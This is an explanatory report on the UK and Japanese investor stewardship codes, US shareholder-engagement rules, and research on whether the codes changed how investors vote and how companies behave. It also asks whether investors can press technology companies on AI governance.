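# Investor stewardship codes and shareholder engagement on AI governance

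## What is stewardship, and how can an outside shareholder press a company?

Stewardship is an investor's oversight of the companies it owns shares in, through dialogue, voting and decisions to buy or sell. These investors are mostly institutions: pension funds, sovereign funds, insurers and the firms that manage money for them. *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) defines stewardship as "the responsible allocation, management and oversight of capital" for the long-term benefit of clients and savers. The code is published by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's regulator of audit and corporate governance.

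A stewardship code is a set of principles, usually voluntary, on how institutions should practise stewardship and report on it. Codes commonly use "comply or explain", under which an investor that has signed up (a signatory) either follows a principle or says publicly why it does not. Japan's code takes this approach. Under the draft revision of the Financial Services Agency's *Principles for Responsible Institutional Investors* (2025), the code has no legal force, and an investor may set aside a principle that does not suit it if it gives a sufficient reason.

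Institutions need such oversight because shareholders do not run companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that US state law gives that job to the board of directors, which leaves daily business to executives. Directors and executives may overpay themselves, expand the company beyond what benefits shareholders, or avoid risks that a diversified owner would accept. Shareholder votes are one check on this. But an outside shareholder (one who is not a founder, executive or strategic business partner of the company) can almost never order a company to do anything, and can mostly just make it uncomfortable to refuse.

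### Who votes a saver's shares

When a saver pays into a workplace pension, the pension scheme is the asset owner, the body that provides the money. It usually hires an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee. A large scheme can ask for a segregated mandate, a portfolio that the manager runs for that client alone, and can vote the shares itself or tell the manager how to vote them. Other schemes buy into a pooled fund, which combines their money with that of other clients. *Pass-through voting* (Gosling and Gomtsyan, 2026) explains that the manager of a pooled fund votes by default.

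In Britain the chain is often longer. The Taskforce on Pension Scheme Voting Implementation (2021), set up by a pensions minister, described schemes that invest through an insurer. The insurer contracts to pay the scheme the return on a chosen fund. The insurer owns the units in that fund, another party further along the chain owns the shares, and the scheme owns only a claim under its contract. The company typically sees only the name of a custodian, the institution that holds securities for safekeeping, with all the manager's votes combined in one block. Some trustees who asked about voting were told that they had no shares and therefore no votes. Most insurers cannot tell the manager how to vote either.

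Managers have begun to hand some votes back to clients, a practice known as pass-through voting. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, ran $8.79 trillion of index equity in June 2026. Clients with $3.96 trillion of that could choose how to vote their portion, and those who did so held $923 billion, about a tenth of the total. Gosling and Gomtsyan interviewed people at 33 organisations in the British investment chain and repeatedly heard the worry that a manager who no longer controls the votes has less to bargain with in a meeting. At a tenth of the money, this is not yet much of a problem. Managers still cast most of the votes in pooled funds, and *Voting Choice* (2026), a paper on the same trend, notes that their votes often decide important ballots. What shareholders will do therefore depends largely on the stewardship teams of big asset managers.

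### What each kind of pressure can force

Engagement, the dialogue in which an investor asks a company to change or disclose something, usually starts in a private meeting. Directors may ignore the request, so the investor's influence depends on its votes, and US law restricts how openly a large investor may mention them. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake. A passive investor may use a short form, Schedule 13G. An investor that seeks to influence control must file the more detailed Schedule 13D within five business days and amend it within two business days of any material change. This is a heavy burden for a manager with large stakes in hundreds of companies.

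The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017) draws the line between the two forms in guidance that it has kept revising. The guidance since February 2025 is roughly that an investor may tell a company what it thinks and how its views could affect its vote, but may lose the short form if it recommends a specific change and implies that its support for directors depends on the company's response. BlackRock and Vanguard, another giant index manager, suspended their meetings with companies after this revision. BlackRock resumed on February 24 and Vanguard in early March, according to *Both Vanguard and BlackRock Resume Engagements Following Corp Fin Guidance* (2025). Further answers from September 2026 soften the guidance slightly, for instance for meetings that the company requests. The managers can still vote against a director, but that vote gives them less influence because they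 now hesitate to say beforehand what change would avoid it.

In collaborative engagement, several investors press a company together. If they agree on how to vote, the reporting rules count them as a single holder, so a few small funds risk crossing the 5% line with their combined holdings.

Shareholders' strongest right is the vote on directors, but in an ordinary year each seat has only one candidate. Under plurality voting, the default rule in most US states, that candidate wins with a single vote in favour. The Congressional Research Service reports that nearly 90% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had moved to a majority standard by 2017. Even at those companies, a director who falls short often only offers to resign, and the board can decline. A protest vote can still work because it embarrasses a named person, but large asset managers use it sparingly. The Society for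 Corporate Governance's *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) reports that BlackRock supported about 90% of directors worldwide in 2025 and opposed the others mainly over independence, board composition, pay and directors with too many other posts.

A shareholder can force change at a company by contesting a board election. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with a tiny stake in the oil company ExxonMobil, ran its own candidates and won three board seats by arguing that Exxon needed a credible plan for the energy transition. It won because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which held larger stakes, backed some of its nominees, as Hunter (2026) recounts in *SEC's Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*. What followed has probably made such a win harder to repeat. In October 2026 the SEC issued what Kusnetz (2026), in *SEC Issues Warning to Investment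 Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil*, describes as a rare "report of investigation" into large asset managers and state pension funds. The SEC did not charge the three managers, but Almazora (2026) writes in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* that the report could jeopardize their use of the short form in the 2027 voting season.

All of this depends on votes being proportional to ownership. With dual-class shares, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each, the founder has 100 votes against 90 and wins every election.

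Votes on executive pay are weaker because they are advisory, so a board that loses one can still pay the chief executive as planned. US law requires companies to hold these votes at least every three years, and most hold them annually.

A shareholder proposal lets an investor put a question of its choosing to the annual meeting. Under Rule 14a-8, a US company must print a qualifying proposal in its voting papers, though the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would end that duty. An investor can qualify with as little as $2,000 of stock held for three years, or $25,000 held for one, and has 500 words to make its case.

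By some estimates 98% of proposals are advisory, so the board may refuse to act on them even if a majority votes in favour. A proposal to amend the bylaws, a company's internal rules, can bind the board, but only within limits. The leading case comes from Delaware, where most listed US companies are incorporated. In 2008 its supreme court considered a bylaw that would have required a company to reimburse shareholders for the cost of running rival candidates for the board. The court held that shareholders could properly vote on such a bylaw, but that this one would break state law because it could make directors pay even when they judged payment to be against the company's interest. Ising, Mueller and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, infer in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that some binding bylaws are proper and others are not, and they regard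 much of this law as unsettled. A bylaw that ordered a board to spend a fixed sum on safety would probably meet the same objection as the Delaware bylaw.

Advisory votes influence boards, mainly because directors face re-election. Since 2000, Institutional Shareholder Services, one of the two main firms that advise investors on voting, has generally recommended withholding votes from directors who fail to act on a majority vote. Its rival Glass Lewis expects boards to respond in some way once support passes 30%. According to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, which covered proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004, companies carried out more than 40% of them after 2002, nearly double the earlier rate. Many popular proposals of that period opposed takeover defences, a subject on which big investors largely agreed, so the figure is a poor guide to how companies would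 treat requests about safety.

Many proposals never reach a vote because the company agrees to do something and the investor withdraws the proposal. These settlements resemble contracts, which makes them firmer than an advisory vote, but the parties often keep the terms private and there is no public register of them.

Investors can also go public, with an open letter, a press campaign or an early announcement of how they will vote. Boards do not have to respond, but public pressure may still influence them. In 1970, activists launched Campaign GM, a publicity drive against the carmaker General Motors. Its two proposals won less than 3% of the vote, but within months the company had named its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social conduct. The timing suggests the campaign contributed, though General Motors faced plenty of other pressure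 in those years.

Courts can compel a board only on narrow points. A shareholder can ask a federal judge to stop a company from sending out voting papers that omit a valid proposal. Ising and colleagues report many more such suits in 2026, after SEC staff largely stopped giving their view on which proposals a company may leave out. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for breach of duty, or sue the company for misleading investors. US judges rarely overrule a business decision that informed directors made in good faith, so although a lawsuit may recover money or uncover documents, it is a poor way to change a research budget.

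A shareholder can sell its shares without anyone's consent. But selling ends its influence, since the votes pass to a buyer who may care less about the issue, and it takes no money out of the company. A large enough sale can lower the share price, but only if other investors don't buy. A lower price hurts executives who hold stock and makes new capital more expensive.

An index fund holds the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their size, so it mostly cannot sell a company's shares because of how the company behaves. About 90% of the listed shares that BlackRock manages for clients are in index strategies, according to its *Investment Stewardship By the Numbers Q1 2026* (2026). Because such investors can hardly sell, Japan's draft code says they should put more effort into dialogue and voting.

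### Four conditions for credible pressure

Pressure is credible when directors expect a refusal to cost them something. For an outside shareholder that takes four things:

1. A motive to press. Stewardship costs money, and the investor that pays for it keeps only a sliver of any gain in the company's value.
2. Votes, or another threat that the board must heed. A lawsuit with good prospects would do, as would a rival slate of directors that other holders might support.
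3. Information to judge the answer. Otherwise the company can satisfy the investor with a well-written policy.
4. Willingness to act if refused. Investors call this escalation: stronger steps, such as votes against directors or a sale, when dialogue fails.

The motive may be stronger for a universal owner, an investor so diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. If one company profits by doing damage elsewhere, a universal owner also holds shares in the companies that suffer. The UK code has a principle on such risks, which it describes as those that investors cannot reduce by diversifying.

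An invented case shows how the conditions work together. A pension fund owns 1% of a chipmaker and votes its own shares. In November it asks the board to hire an outside auditor to check whether the company's AI chips are reaching buyers barred by export law. The fund has a modest motive, because a large fine would hurt the shares and the chips could do harm that affects its other holdings. Its 1% stake puts little pressure on the board by itself. But if two index managers with 15% between them have said publicly that they want better export controls, the director who chairs the audit committee has reason to talk to the fund. The director can still ignore the request if the founder holds most of the votes.

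In January the company replies in a two-page letter that a consultant has reviewed its procedures and found them sound. The fund cannot tell whether the consultant saw any sales records, or who chose which offices to visit, so it asks for the terms of the review, but the board declines. By now the fund has missed the early December deadline for a shareholder proposal, which falls 120 days before the anniversary of the date the company sent out the previous year's voting papers. It can still vote against the audit chair in May and say why. If it votes for every director instead, as it did the year before, the board has no reason to respond differently when the fund writes again next November.

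## How do the UK and Japanese stewardship codes work?

Under a stewardship code, that pension fund would be expected to publish a policy on engagement and voting, and then report on what it did. The fund would gain no new power over the chipmaker, but the fund's members could read the report and ask why it voted for every director after the board turned it down. Britain issued the first national code in 2010, after a banking collapse that shareholders had done little to prevent. Japan followed in 2014, mainly because its government wanted faster growth from Japanese companies.

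### Britain, from the bank rescues to the Kingman Review

In August 2007 the shareholders of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) approved its part in a takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, with more than 90% of votes in favour. Fourteen months later the British government had to rescue RBS. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, asked Sir David Walker, a veteran banker, to examine how banks were run. *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks and Other Financial Industry Entities* (2009), known as the Walker Review, partly blamed institutional investors, which had largely gone along as banks borrowed more and more to lift their returns. Walker thought closer scrutiny by large shareholders would have dealt better with weak boards. He recommended that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) take over a code that investors' trade bodies had drafted.

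The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published the first UK code in July 2010. It had seven principles, which applied on a comply-or-explain basis. The code asked investors to publish a stewardship policy and a policy on conflicts of interest, monitor the companies they invested in, set guidelines for escalation, be willing to act with other investors, publish a voting policy, and report periodically on their work. The FRC kept a list of signatories but did not grade their statements. The financial regulator at the time also required the asset managers it authorised to state their commitment to the code or describe their alternative strategy. A manager could meet that rule with a few paragraphs on its website and faced almost no consequences if they were badly written.

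The FRC revised the code in September 2012. It kept the seven principles and stated their purpose, which was to help companies succeed over the long term so that the people who provide the capital prosper too. It also separated the duties of asset owners from those of managers and asked for clearer explanations of conflicts of interest. Signatories still did not need the FRC's approval, and the FRC did not begin grading them until 2016, when it sorted nearly 300 into tiers by the quality of their statements. Managers in the bottom tier had about six months to improve or come off the list. Around 20 came off, and the FRC abolished the tier in 2017.

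The grades covered what investors wrote about their policies rather than what they did. Sir John Kingman made this complaint in his *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), which the government commissioned amid wider doubts about the FRC's work as a regulator. Kingman, who also chaired the insurer and asset manager Legal & General, called the code well-intentioned but "not effective in practice". He wanted it to focus on outcomes, and wrote that the government should seriously consider abolishing it if it kept producing "boilerplate reporting".

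The FRC responded with a much more demanding code, the UK Stewardship Code 2020, published in October 2019. It had 12 principles for investors and six for service providers, such as firms that advise on voting. "Apply and explain" replaced "comply or explain", so a signatory could no longer opt out of a principle by giving a reason. Each year, it had to send the FRC a report on its activities over the previous 12 months and their outcomes, and the FRC could reject the report.

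The FRC rejected a third of the first-round applicants to the 2020 UK Stewardship Code, accepting 125 of 189 organisations, according to IR Impact's *FRC publishes signatories to new UK Stewardship Code* (2021). A few years earlier, there had been hardly any test to pass. Rejected applicants were left off the public list but could apply again. Being left off matters because asset managers compete for pension clients who look at the list. When the FRC later consulted on replacing the 2020 code, a number of respondents asked for feedback or a transition period because of the "commercial sensitivity" of signatory status, according to the FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025).

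This partly addressed Kingman's complaint, because the FRC could now reject a report that described no outcomes. But the FRC still could not easily tell whether a company had changed because an investor asked or would have changed anyway. Academic studies of the code's effects have had to address that question.

### The 2026 version

The current code took effect on January 1, 2026. It cuts the 12 principles for investors to six:

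1. Integrate stewardship with investment decisions.
2. Identify and respond to market-wide and systemic risks.
3. Engage to maintain or enhance the value of assets.
4. Actively exercise rights and responsibilities, which for shares mainly means voting.
5. Take stewardship into account when choosing and overseeing external managers.
6. Monitor service providers and hold them to account.

An investor reports only on what it does. A pension fund whose assets are all run by outside managers can skip the principles on engagement and voting and instead describe how it supervises those managers, perhaps with a few of their case studies. As a rough guide, the Financial Reporting Council expects an investor to report on engagement if it runs at least 10% of its assets directly, and on overseeing managers if it places at least 10% with them. Service providers have four principles of their own, one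 for all of them and one each for proxy advisers (firms that research ballots and recommend votes), investment consultants, and firms that engage with companies on clients' behalf.

Signatories now submit two documents, which they may combine. The Policy and Context Disclosure covers matters that change slowly: the investor's beliefs, staff, policies, conflicts of interest and dialogue with clients, with a breakdown of its assets by type and region. Signatories must submit it every four years, or sooner if a change in the organisation makes it out of date. They must submit the Activities and Outcomes Report every year. The investor's governing body must approve both documents, and its chair, chief executive or chief investment officer must sign them.

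The code lists short prompts under each principle, and the FRC assesses the annual report against them. For example, a signatory should explain how it chose the issues it engaged on, what it wanted, which methods it used, and how much progress it made. It should also link to its voting records, give the proportion of shares it voted, and explain some of its voting decisions. Signatories should disclose setbacks as well. The FRC publishes longer guidance, but signatories do not have to follow it.

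The 2020 code had separate principles on engagement, collaboration and escalation. The FRC merged them because it regards collaboration and escalation as tools that an investor may not need in a given year. Some respondents worried that investors would think the two now mattered less. The FRC's reasoning is reasonable, since requiring investors to report an escalation every year would produce some token escalations. But under the new prompt, investors explain how and why they escalated "where you have done so". An investor that never escalates therefore has nothing to explain, even though a request carries weight only if the investor is willing to act when it is refused.

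The FRC treated 2026 as a transition year. It removed no existing signatory that applied for renewal, but it fully assessed new applicants. It will resume assessing all applicants in 2027, according to its *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026*. By July 2026, 191 organisations had met the conditions of the new code, six of them new asset managers. Because renewing signatories could not lose their place, that total is a weak guide to the quality of the reports.

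In its first review of the reports, the FRC (2026) found that about 70% were shorter than the year before, and that the average cut in length was 20%. It praised the case studies of engagement but wanted more detail on how signatories oversee their external managers in practice. This gap matters because many savers depend on an outside manager to vote for them. From 2027, the FRC aims to talk to each signatory about its reporting on a rolling three-year cycle.

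### The new definition of stewardship

Under the 2020 definition, the lasting value investors created for clients was also supposed to bring "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The 2026 definition includes only "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". Under its supporting text, investors should take account of long-term risks and opportunities while "having regard to" the economy, the environment and society, because beneficiaries' interests depend on them.

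The FRC changed the wording because some people had misread it as requiring every signatory to show that it had achieved the wider benefits as separate objectives. In the FRC's view, each signatory can choose whether to adopt such objectives. The law firm Linklaters also concludes, in *UK FRC's streamlined Stewardship Code 2026 redefines long-term sustainable value*, that shareholders decide what long-term sustainable value means for their own investments.

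The FRC's first draft had gone further, saying only that stewardship supporting sustainable returns "may lead to wider benefits". Minerva Analytics, a service provider and signatory to the code, objected that "may" made the link ambiguous and weakened the idea that responsible stewardship always considers systemic risks. *Definition Downgrade* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025), an article published by Minerva, describes asset owners and managers as alarmed by the draft. Other respondents suggested borrowing from section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, under which directors promote the success of their company while having regard to matters such as its effect on the community and the environment. The FRC did so and dropped the sentence with "may".

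Other respondents worried about the word "sustainable" because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority restricts how investment firms use such terms to describe their products, but the two regulators saw no conflict.

The change to the definition of stewardship has probably removed a useful argument more than a duty, because by the FRC's account the old wording never obliged anyone to deliver benefits to society. An investor that wants an AI developer to spend more on safety for the public's sake could once have cited the definition itself, but now has to explain how unsafe AI would harm its own clients. A universal owner can do this fairly easily under the principle on systemic risk, but an investor with a few concentrated holdings will find it harder.

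### Japan's code as growth policy

Japan's stewardship code began as part of the growth strategy of a government that took office in December 2012 promising to end years of deflation. The strategy, the "third arrow" of the government's economic policy, called for a code by the end of 2013. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator, convened a council of experts, which met six times and finished the code in February 2014. By the end of that May, 127 institutions had accepted it (Mondo Visione, 2014).

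The Japanese code resembles the British one of 2010, with principles on policy, conflicts of interest, monitoring, engagement, voting and reporting, and another on having the necessary skills. But it is gentler towards companies. Investors should seek "an understanding in common" with them through "purposeful dialogue", and the code does not call on investors to interfere in the details of management. It has no principle on escalation. A note in the Financial Services Agency's draft of the latest revision acknowledges that the two sides may end a dialogue by agreeing to disagree.

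The first revision of Japan's code, in May 2017, asked investors to publish each vote at each company, or explain why they would not. Until then the code had asked only for totals, such as how often an investor opposed directors across all its companies. Many Japanese asset managers belong to financial groups that do other business with the same companies, and totals can hide lenient voting at companies that are clients of a manager's parent group. Some feared that publication would focus attention on the number of votes for and against, and lead investors to vote mechanically. The code's drafters acknowledged the concern but gave more weight to transparency towards the people whose money the managers invest.

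A second revision in March 2020 added sustainability, meaning environmental and social matters as well as governance, and tied it to each investor's strategy and to companies' long-term value. Under the revised code, investors should give reasons for important votes. The revision also added an eighth principle for service providers, under which proxy advisers should have enough staff to research accurately and should disclose how they reach their recommendations.

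### The revision of June 2025

The FSA completed the third revision on June 26, 2025, after 46 individuals and institutions commented on the draft. The revision made three main changes.

The new text calls collaborative engagement "an important option", while the old one said it could be beneficial "as necessary". A consultant quoted in Net Zero Investor's *Stronger together* blamed a lack of clear rules for investors' past caution about acting together in Japan. Several comments on the draft were about investors' conduct, including that they should not approach companies aggressively on the strength of their combined shareholdings or use joint engagement to pursue short-term profit.

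The revision also helps companies identify the investors behind the custodians on their share registers. Under the new guidance, investors should tell a company how many of its shares they hold if it asks, and should publish in advance a policy on how they answer such requests. The previous code had only a note that this "may be desirable", according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune.

This helps investors with large stakes more than those with small ones. A company that learns its critic owns 0.1% may read the next letter less carefully, though a note in the code warns against letting the size of a holding drive the dialogue.

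Legislation may soon back up the request. *Proposed Beneficial Shareholder Identification System in the Companies Act Reform Package* (Miyake and Nomura, 2026) describes a proposal from Japan's Ministry of Justice that would let a listed company send a question up the chain of custodians to whoever has authority to instruct the vote. Intermediaries that deliberately or recklessly withheld the answer would face fines. After a consultation in spring 2026, the ministry's advisory council added a possible suspension of voting rights. Most business respondents had wanted tougher treatment, while asset managers preferred the milder version. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027 at the earliest.

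The third change was to shorten the code, which the FSA had never done before. In *Revision of the Stewardship Code* (2025), the FSA explains that detailed requirements can turn "comply or explain" into a formality, so it removed or simplified passages that investors had already absorbed into their practice, though it says those passages still matter. It also dropped the expectation of a review about every three years.

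### Acting together under Japan's May 2026 rules

Japan's code could recommend joint engagement, but the law on large shareholdings made it risky. An investor with more than 5% of a Japanese listed company must file a report within five business days and update it when the stake changes by one percentage point or more. The law adds together the stakes of "joint holders", which include investors who have agreed to vote together.

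Suppose three institutions each own 3% of a company and agree to vote against its chair. Under the old rules, they became joint holders of 9%, and each had to track the others' trades. An exemption that took effect on May 1, 2026 lets them make the agreement without adding up their stakes. To qualify, they must all be institutional investors, and their agreement must be limited to a specified resolution at a single shareholders' meeting and settle whether they will vote for or against it. An agreement to oppose the chair for the next five years would not qualify, nor would an agreement to vote however one of the three decides.

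The exemption also fails if the investors intend to make an "act of material proposal" together. The FSA's *Laws, Regulations, and Q&As Regarding the "Act of Material Proposal"* (2025) explains how the agency reads this phrase, though it decides each case on its facts. The subject of the proposal has to be on a statutory list, and how the law treats it depends on the subject:

- Some subjects are so weighty that raising them even in a private meeting will generally count. Examples are replacing the chief executive, nominating a particular person as a director, and closing a core business.
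- Other listed subjects, such as a major change in dividend policy or the closure of a minor business, count only if the investor leaves management no free choice. It does that by filing a shareholder proposal, campaigning in public without the company's consent, or hinting that it will do either.
- Subjects that are not on the list do not count at all.

The list leaves room for many requests about AI. A request that a company publish safety test results, or explain who on the board oversees AI, does not appear to fall under any listed subject. Three institutions could make such a request jointly and then agree how to vote on a related resolution at the next meeting. If they asked the company to stop developing AI systems that were its core business, they would probably be making a material proposal from the first conversation.

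The same test matters to a large investor acting alone. Financial institutions that trade constantly can use a lighter reporting schedule, with checks on two dates a month, if they hold no more than 10% and do not intend to make a material proposal. Under the FSA's reading, such an investor may tell a company exactly how it plans to vote and still use the lighter schedule, as long as it is explaining its plans and not in substance demanding action on a listed subject. Since US rules still count investors who agree on a vote as a single holder, the written rules now give institutions more freedom to press a company together in Japan than in the US.

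The FSA does not want investors to press companies too hard. In July 2026 it finished revising the separate code on how Japanese companies should govern themselves, and it sent investors a one-page *Message to Institutional Investors Who Have Accepted the Stewardship Code* (2026). It said investors should not push a company simply by quoting the governance code's wording without considering the company's circumstances. The agency also said that short-term, one-sided demands undermine trust, and that it will monitor whether investors' dialogue with companies follows the stewardship code.

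### Supervision, sanctions and reach

Both regulators expect stewardship to serve clients by increasing the long-term value of their investments. The UK code began as a response to shareholders' failure to restrain banks, and the Japanese code as a way to promote growth, but the two have become more similar. The FRC (2025) presented its new code as support for "economic growth and investment" and stressed its lighter reporting burden.

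The UK and Japanese regulators supervise their codes differently. In the UK, the FRC reads each applicant's annual report and can refuse to list the applicant. In Japan, an investor declares on its website that it accepts the code, publishes the disclosures expected under the code, and sends the FSA the web address. The FSA then adds the investor to a table. Under the Japanese code, asset managers should evaluate their own performance and publish the results, but the FSA does not grade investors as part of the listing process.

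The table shows that Japanese signatories face little consequence for letting their disclosures lapse. The FSA asked them to update their disclosures for the third revision by the end of December 2025. Six months later, the FSA's *Stewardship Code* (2026) page listed 354 institutions, of which 295 had accepted the revised version. The other 59 stayed on the list because they had accepted some version since 2014, although a column marks them as out of date. Neither country's code imposes fines for weak reports, but the UK can remove an institution from its list, which is a mild but real penalty.

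The FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026) lists 290 signatories: 197 asset managers, 74 asset owners and 19 service providers. Six months earlier, 291 signatories had £57.3 trillion under management, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026). Japan's code has 354 signatories, including 222 investment managers, 89 pension funds and 26 insurers. The two totals are not very comparable because one of Japan's pension entries is a collective one with 285 member funds.

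Neither code places any duty on the companies that investors own, at home or abroad, but the codes differ in how far they cover a signatory's overseas assets. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* page, the British code is open to managers that serve UK clients or invest in UK assets, so a New York firm that does either can sign it. The FRC also wants the examples in a signatory's report to reflect where its assets are, and wants an explanation if they do not. Japan's code mainly concerns investors in Japanese listed shares, and largely leaves them to decide whether to apply it to other assets where that would serve its purpose. A firm may sign both codes, as the Japanese manager SuMi TRUST AM does, according to its *UK Stewardship Code Policy and Context Disclosure* (2026).

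### AI and the holder of US technology shares

The UK Stewardship Code 2026 does not mention AI. Its list of issues for signatories to consider includes climate change, diversity, pay and audit quality. Japan's March 2025 draft does not mention AI either, and nothing in the FSA's account of the final revision suggests that the agency added it. Both codes are general by design, so investors can still include AI in their stewardship, but they have to do so on their own initiative.

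If a London asset manager has 40% of its money in US shares, including large holdings in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, the FRC would expect a fair share of its examples to come from American companies, but those examples could all be about executive pay. If the manager names AI as a systemic risk, the prompts also cover how the risk relates to its investments, whether it has raised the matter with companies or policymakers, and what came of any escalation. A manager that leaves AI off its list of risks gets no such prompts about AI. The FRC assesses how well a signatory explains its priorities, but the code does not set those priorities.

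Votes are somewhat easier to trace because the manager must link to its voting records. A client can look up how the manager voted on an AI proposal at Alphabet, for example. But the manager has to explain only some of its votes, and it chooses which ones.

A Tokyo insurer with the same American shares has to report even less. Under Japan's code, investors should spot early any issue that could seriously reduce a company's value, and an insurer could well decide that AI is such an issue at Microsoft. But the code mainly covers Japanese shares, and it lets investors judge which risks matter. The insurer could oppose every AI proposal at Microsoft, never raise the subject with the company, and keep its place in the FSA's table. The London manager could do the same and still pass the FRC's assessment if it reported well on other subjects.

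## Have the codes changed what investors and companies do?

The London manager and the Tokyo insurer can both stay on the official lists without ever mentioning AI to Microsoft. The codes may still have changed what investors report, how they vote and engage, and how companies behave as a result, though the evidence gets weaker in that order. Investors clearly report more than they used to, and Japanese institutions have become slightly more willing to vote against management. Whether companies run themselves differently is much less certain.

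### What investors report

The main evidence on the 2020 version of the UK code comes from research that the FRC itself commissioned. Between May and September 2021, Tilba, Wilson and colleagues surveyed investors and held 40 interviews with asset managers and asset owners for *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting*. The survey covered 51 asset managers but only four asset owners, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

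Every organisation in the sample had reorganised to bring stewardship closer to its investment decisions. Some had set up oversight committees, and one mid-sized manager had its stewardship team report directly to the chief investment officer. Managers and owners also said they had put more staff and money into stewardship. Managers with over £250 billion had an average of 22 people who spent at least half their time on it, while those with under £50 billion had four. Interviewees thought the new emphasis on outcomes had caused a major change in behaviour. Sustainable Investor reported that they also described regular disagreements between stewardship staff and portfolio managers, which is a mildly encouraging sign that stewardship teams do more than write reports.

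The study surveyed only investors that had applied to sign the code and were waiting for the FRC's decision, so it has no comparison group of similar investors that had not applied. The researchers concealed respondents' identities to encourage candour, but the FRC had an interest in the result and the work took place under its "direct supervision", according to Minerva Analytics' *Stewardship Benchmarking Project*. Clients were also asking more about climate and other social issues in those years, so many of these managers might have hired people anyway. The study shows that applicants reorganised, but it is weak evidence that the code caused this.

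Some respondents also found it hard to say what a good outcome of their own work looked like, or whether a company had changed because of it.

Dionysia Katelouzou, a company law scholar at King's College London who also worked on the FRC's study, applied topic modelling to the disclosure statements of activist investors that had signed the UK code. Topic modelling is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The signatories understood stewardship in different ways, and only a small group looked ready to take on individual companies in the way the code was meant to encourage. These statements of intent are useful evidence of how investors describe themselves, but they can't show what an investor did when a board refused a request.

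### How investors vote and engage

Votes are easier to study than reports, especially in Japan, where listed companies have had to disclose the count on each resolution since 2010. Tsukioka's *The Impact of Japan's Stewardship Code on Shareholder Voting* uses these counts for 3,601 non-financial companies from 2010 to 2016. Average opposition to the appointment of a chief executive rose from 2.8% of votes before the code to 3.3% after it.

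The vote counts do not show how each investor voted, so Tsukioka inferred it from ownership. If opposition grew more at companies where signatories held more shares, the signatories had probably changed how they voted. Tsukioka compared them with non-signatories of the same types, which were insurers and trust banks (banks that also manage other people's assets).

The results are clearest for companies whose return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) was below their industry's median. Before the code, each extra percentage point of such a company's shares held by signatory insurers was associated with about 0.05 points less opposition to its chief executive. Afterwards, it was associated with 0.03 points more. For signatory trust banks, the figure changed from 0.21 points less to 0.03 points more. So institutions that had reliably backed management stopped doing so when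 profits were poor. But the average stakes were small, about 2.3% for the insurers and 0.5% for the trust banks, and at those levels each shift amounts to less than a fifth of a percentage point of the vote.

Business ties seem to have held some investors back. Trust banks that also lent money to a company showed no clear change, although insurers turned against weak chief executives even at companies they lent to. Ordinary banks and corporate shareholders, which the code does not cover, kept supporting management.

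The comparison with non-signatories is fragile because a few unusual holdings could account for the result. Nearly all the big institutions had signed, so non-signatory insurers owned an average of just 0.07% of a company and non-signatory trust banks 0.04%.

Two other findings suggest that something besides the code affected the votes. Among companies with no foreign shareholders, opposition to the chief executive grew after the code by only 0.06 points more at less profitable companies than at profitable ones. Where foreigners held 9% of the shares, about the average, the gap was roughly 0.8 points. Foreign managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity had signed the code, so it may have influenced them. But Institutional Shareholder Services was also recommending votes against the top managers of Japanese companies with persistently low returns on equity, and Tsukioka's data cannot separate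 the effect of its advice from that of the code.

After the code, each percentage point of pension fund ownership was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more opposition at less profitable companies. That increase is too large to come from the pension funds' votes alone. A fund with 1% of the shares can cast somewhat more than 1% of the votes if some other shareholders don't vote, but it would cast nearly 2% only if almost half the shares went unvoted. Pension funds probably tended to own companies where other investors were also becoming dissatisfied.

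The 2017 revision is a better test because it made one specific change, asking investors to publish each vote at each company. Uchida and Yoshikawa (2025), in *The Differential Effect of Regulatory Signals on Shareholder Dissent*, found that this affected dissent more where domestic institutions held more shares and less where foreign institutions did. According to Waseda University's *Enhancing Shareholder Accountability* (2025), the study covered 7,887 votes on directors at 495 of Japan's largest companies, and there was "little to no change" in voting at companies with more foreign institutional owners. Dissent grew most against directors who appeared to be failing or unqualified, so investors were apparently not opposing management just to look tough.

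The authors think domestic institutions responded more because they depend on Japanese regulators for their standing. Asialaw reported that some overseas investors opposed publishing their individual votes and took no steps to do so, a simpler reason that may also have contributed. A general rise in shareholder dissatisfaction with Japanese boards in 2017 would not easily explain the difference, because it should have appeared among foreign investors too.

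The paper *Every Vote Counts*, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024), compares countries that adopted similar disclosure rules between 2013 and 2021 with countries that had not adopted them by 2021. After adoption, the chance that shareholders would defeat a management proposal doubled, but only to about 1%, a rise of half a percentage point. Significant dissent short of defeat also became more common.

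Shareholder opposition in Japan has continued to grow. In the year to June 2024, 13.1% of resolutions at Nikkei 225 companies drew at least 10% of votes against, according to The Japan Times (2024). This trend has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the code contributed.

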